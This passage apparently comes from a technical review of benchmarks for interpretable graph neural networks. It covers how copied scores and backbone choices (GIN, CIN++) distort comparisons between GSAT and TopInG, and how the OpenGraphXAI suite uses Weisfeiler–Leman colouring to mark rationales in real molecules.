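Papers often agree only because they copy earlier scores, as with the 71.97% that reappears in the 2026 paper. Xin and colleagues also repeat the 2022 scores of GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and DIR wherever the datasets overlap. Their row for MatchExplainer, a post-hoc method from 2023, contains four scores identical to the 2022 scores of a different method, the information bottleneck of Yu and colleagues, so the row is probably at least partly mislabelled.

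Mixing results from different sources can change the ranking. In the 2025 table, PGExplainer scores 72.34%, about seven points above GSAT's 65.25%. In the 2022 evaluation, where one team ran both methods, they were practically tied.

The 2025 figures show roughly how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the backbone. Going from GSAT with GIN to TopInG with CIN++ adds 27.6 points of explanation AUC. Changing only the method adds 15.6 points with GIN and 12.6 with CIN++, while changing only the backbone adds 15.0 points for GSAT and 12.0 for TopInG. Method and backbone therefore each account for about half of the gain. Starting from the 2022 figure for GSAT with GIN, changing only the method would add just 8.9 points.

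The choice of backbone affects accuracy much more than the choice of method. Switching from GIN to CIN++ adds 20.5 points for GSAT and 27.5 for TopInG, while switching from GSAT to TopInG adds 4.8 points with GIN and 11.8 with CIN++.

Part of the backbone's gain may come from knowledge of the benchmarks. Xin and colleagues limited the cycles through which CIN++ passes messages to a maximum length of five, because most of the motifs in their datasets contain no cycles longer than that. A chemist who didn't already know the rationales couldn't choose the limit this way. Xin and colleagues also used three layers for CIN++ and two for GIN, so depth may contribute too.

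A more powerful backbone doesn't always help. On BA-2Motifs, CIN++ lowered GSAT's explanation AUC from 98.9% to 91.1%. Xin and colleagues suggest that the larger network makes it easier for all of GSAT's scores to collapse to $r$. GSAT with PNA, at 88.66%, beats TopInG with GIN, so ranking methods means little unless the methods share a backbone.

### OpenGraphXAI

The OpenGraphXAI suite (Fontanesi et al., 2025) has 15 datasets of real molecules with automatically marked rationales. It relies on Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, a procedure that colours each atom according to its surroundings. At first, the colour stands for the element. In each round, every atom gets a new colour that depends on its neighbours' colours, so after three rounds the colour describes the surroundings up to three bonds away.

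In butan-1-ol, the chain of four carbons with a hydroxy group at one end, only one carbon has both a carbon and an oxygen as neighbours. After one round, that carbon has a colour of its own. The method looks for colours that are much more common under one label than under the other:

$$\Delta\text{freq}(c)=\text{freq}_1(c)-\text{freq}_0(c)$$

Here $\text{freq}_y(c)$ is the number of molecules with label $y$ that contain colour $c$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 active molecules and 200 of 1,000 inactive ones contain it, a difference of 400. The method keeps the 600 active molecules with the colour and the 800 inactive ones without it, and discards the other 600. In the remaining molecules, the colour predicts the label perfectly. The marked rationale consists of every atom with that colour and its surroundings, which in butan-1-ol would be the oxygen and the two nearest carbons.

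Message passing can distinguish at most the patterns that this colouring does, so a suitable GNN can learn the marked patterns. Five of the datasets have a marked pattern for each label, and ten have one for only one label. They range from 901 to 5,872 molecules, and the published code can generate more than 2,000 further datasets. The patterns needn't correspond to functional groups or have any chemical meaning.

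Fontanesi and colleagues trained a GIN on each dataset and compared four post-hoc explainers with random scores. CAM was best on 13 of the 15 datasets. Its AUC averaged about 85% over all 20 marked patterns, compared with 66% for integrated gradients, 55% for GNNExplainer and 31% for Saliency, which uses the size of the output's gradient at each node. Random scores averaged 49%.

In a statistical test of the explainers' average ranks, only CAM differed significantly from random scores. The other three explainers were not equally uninformative, however. Saliency scored 1.8% on one dataset and below 25% on most of the patterns, so its ranking was often nearly reversed. CAM has an advantage in this experiment because it computes its scores directly from the network's last layer, though it works only with certain architectures, including the one used here.

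Fontanesi and colleagues calculated that at least seven datasets were needed to show a difference among the explainers at the 1% significance level. Many papers on interpretable GNNs use fewer datasets with known rationales, and several of those datasets are variants of the same artificial graphs.

The problem that Faber and colleagues described persists with real molecules. In the dataset called charlie, the pattern for one label needs no rounds of colouring, so it is just a type of atom, while the pattern for the other label needs three rounds. The selected network has only one layer, which passes information across a single bond, so it can't have recognised the second pattern as a whole. It still classified every test molecule correctly, and may well have done so by detecting the atom and predicting the other label by default. The best explainer scored 100% on the first label but only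 60% on the second. The lower score probably reflects the annotation more than the explainers.

The published comparison covers only post-hoc explainers, so it doesn't show how GSAT or TopInG would perform on these molecules. Each label also has at most one marked pattern, which leaves out most of the variety TopInG was designed for.

OpenGraphXAI also lacks a spurious correlation of known strength. Spurious-Motif has one, but its graphs are artificial. The same filtering could add such a correlation to a dataset of real molecules. Researchers could choose a second, irrelevant pattern and select molecules so that the pattern accompanies the label in 90% of the training set but is unrelated to it in the test set. They could then check whether an extractor that ignores a misleading tree or wheel in Spurious-Motif also ignores a misleading piece of a real molecule.
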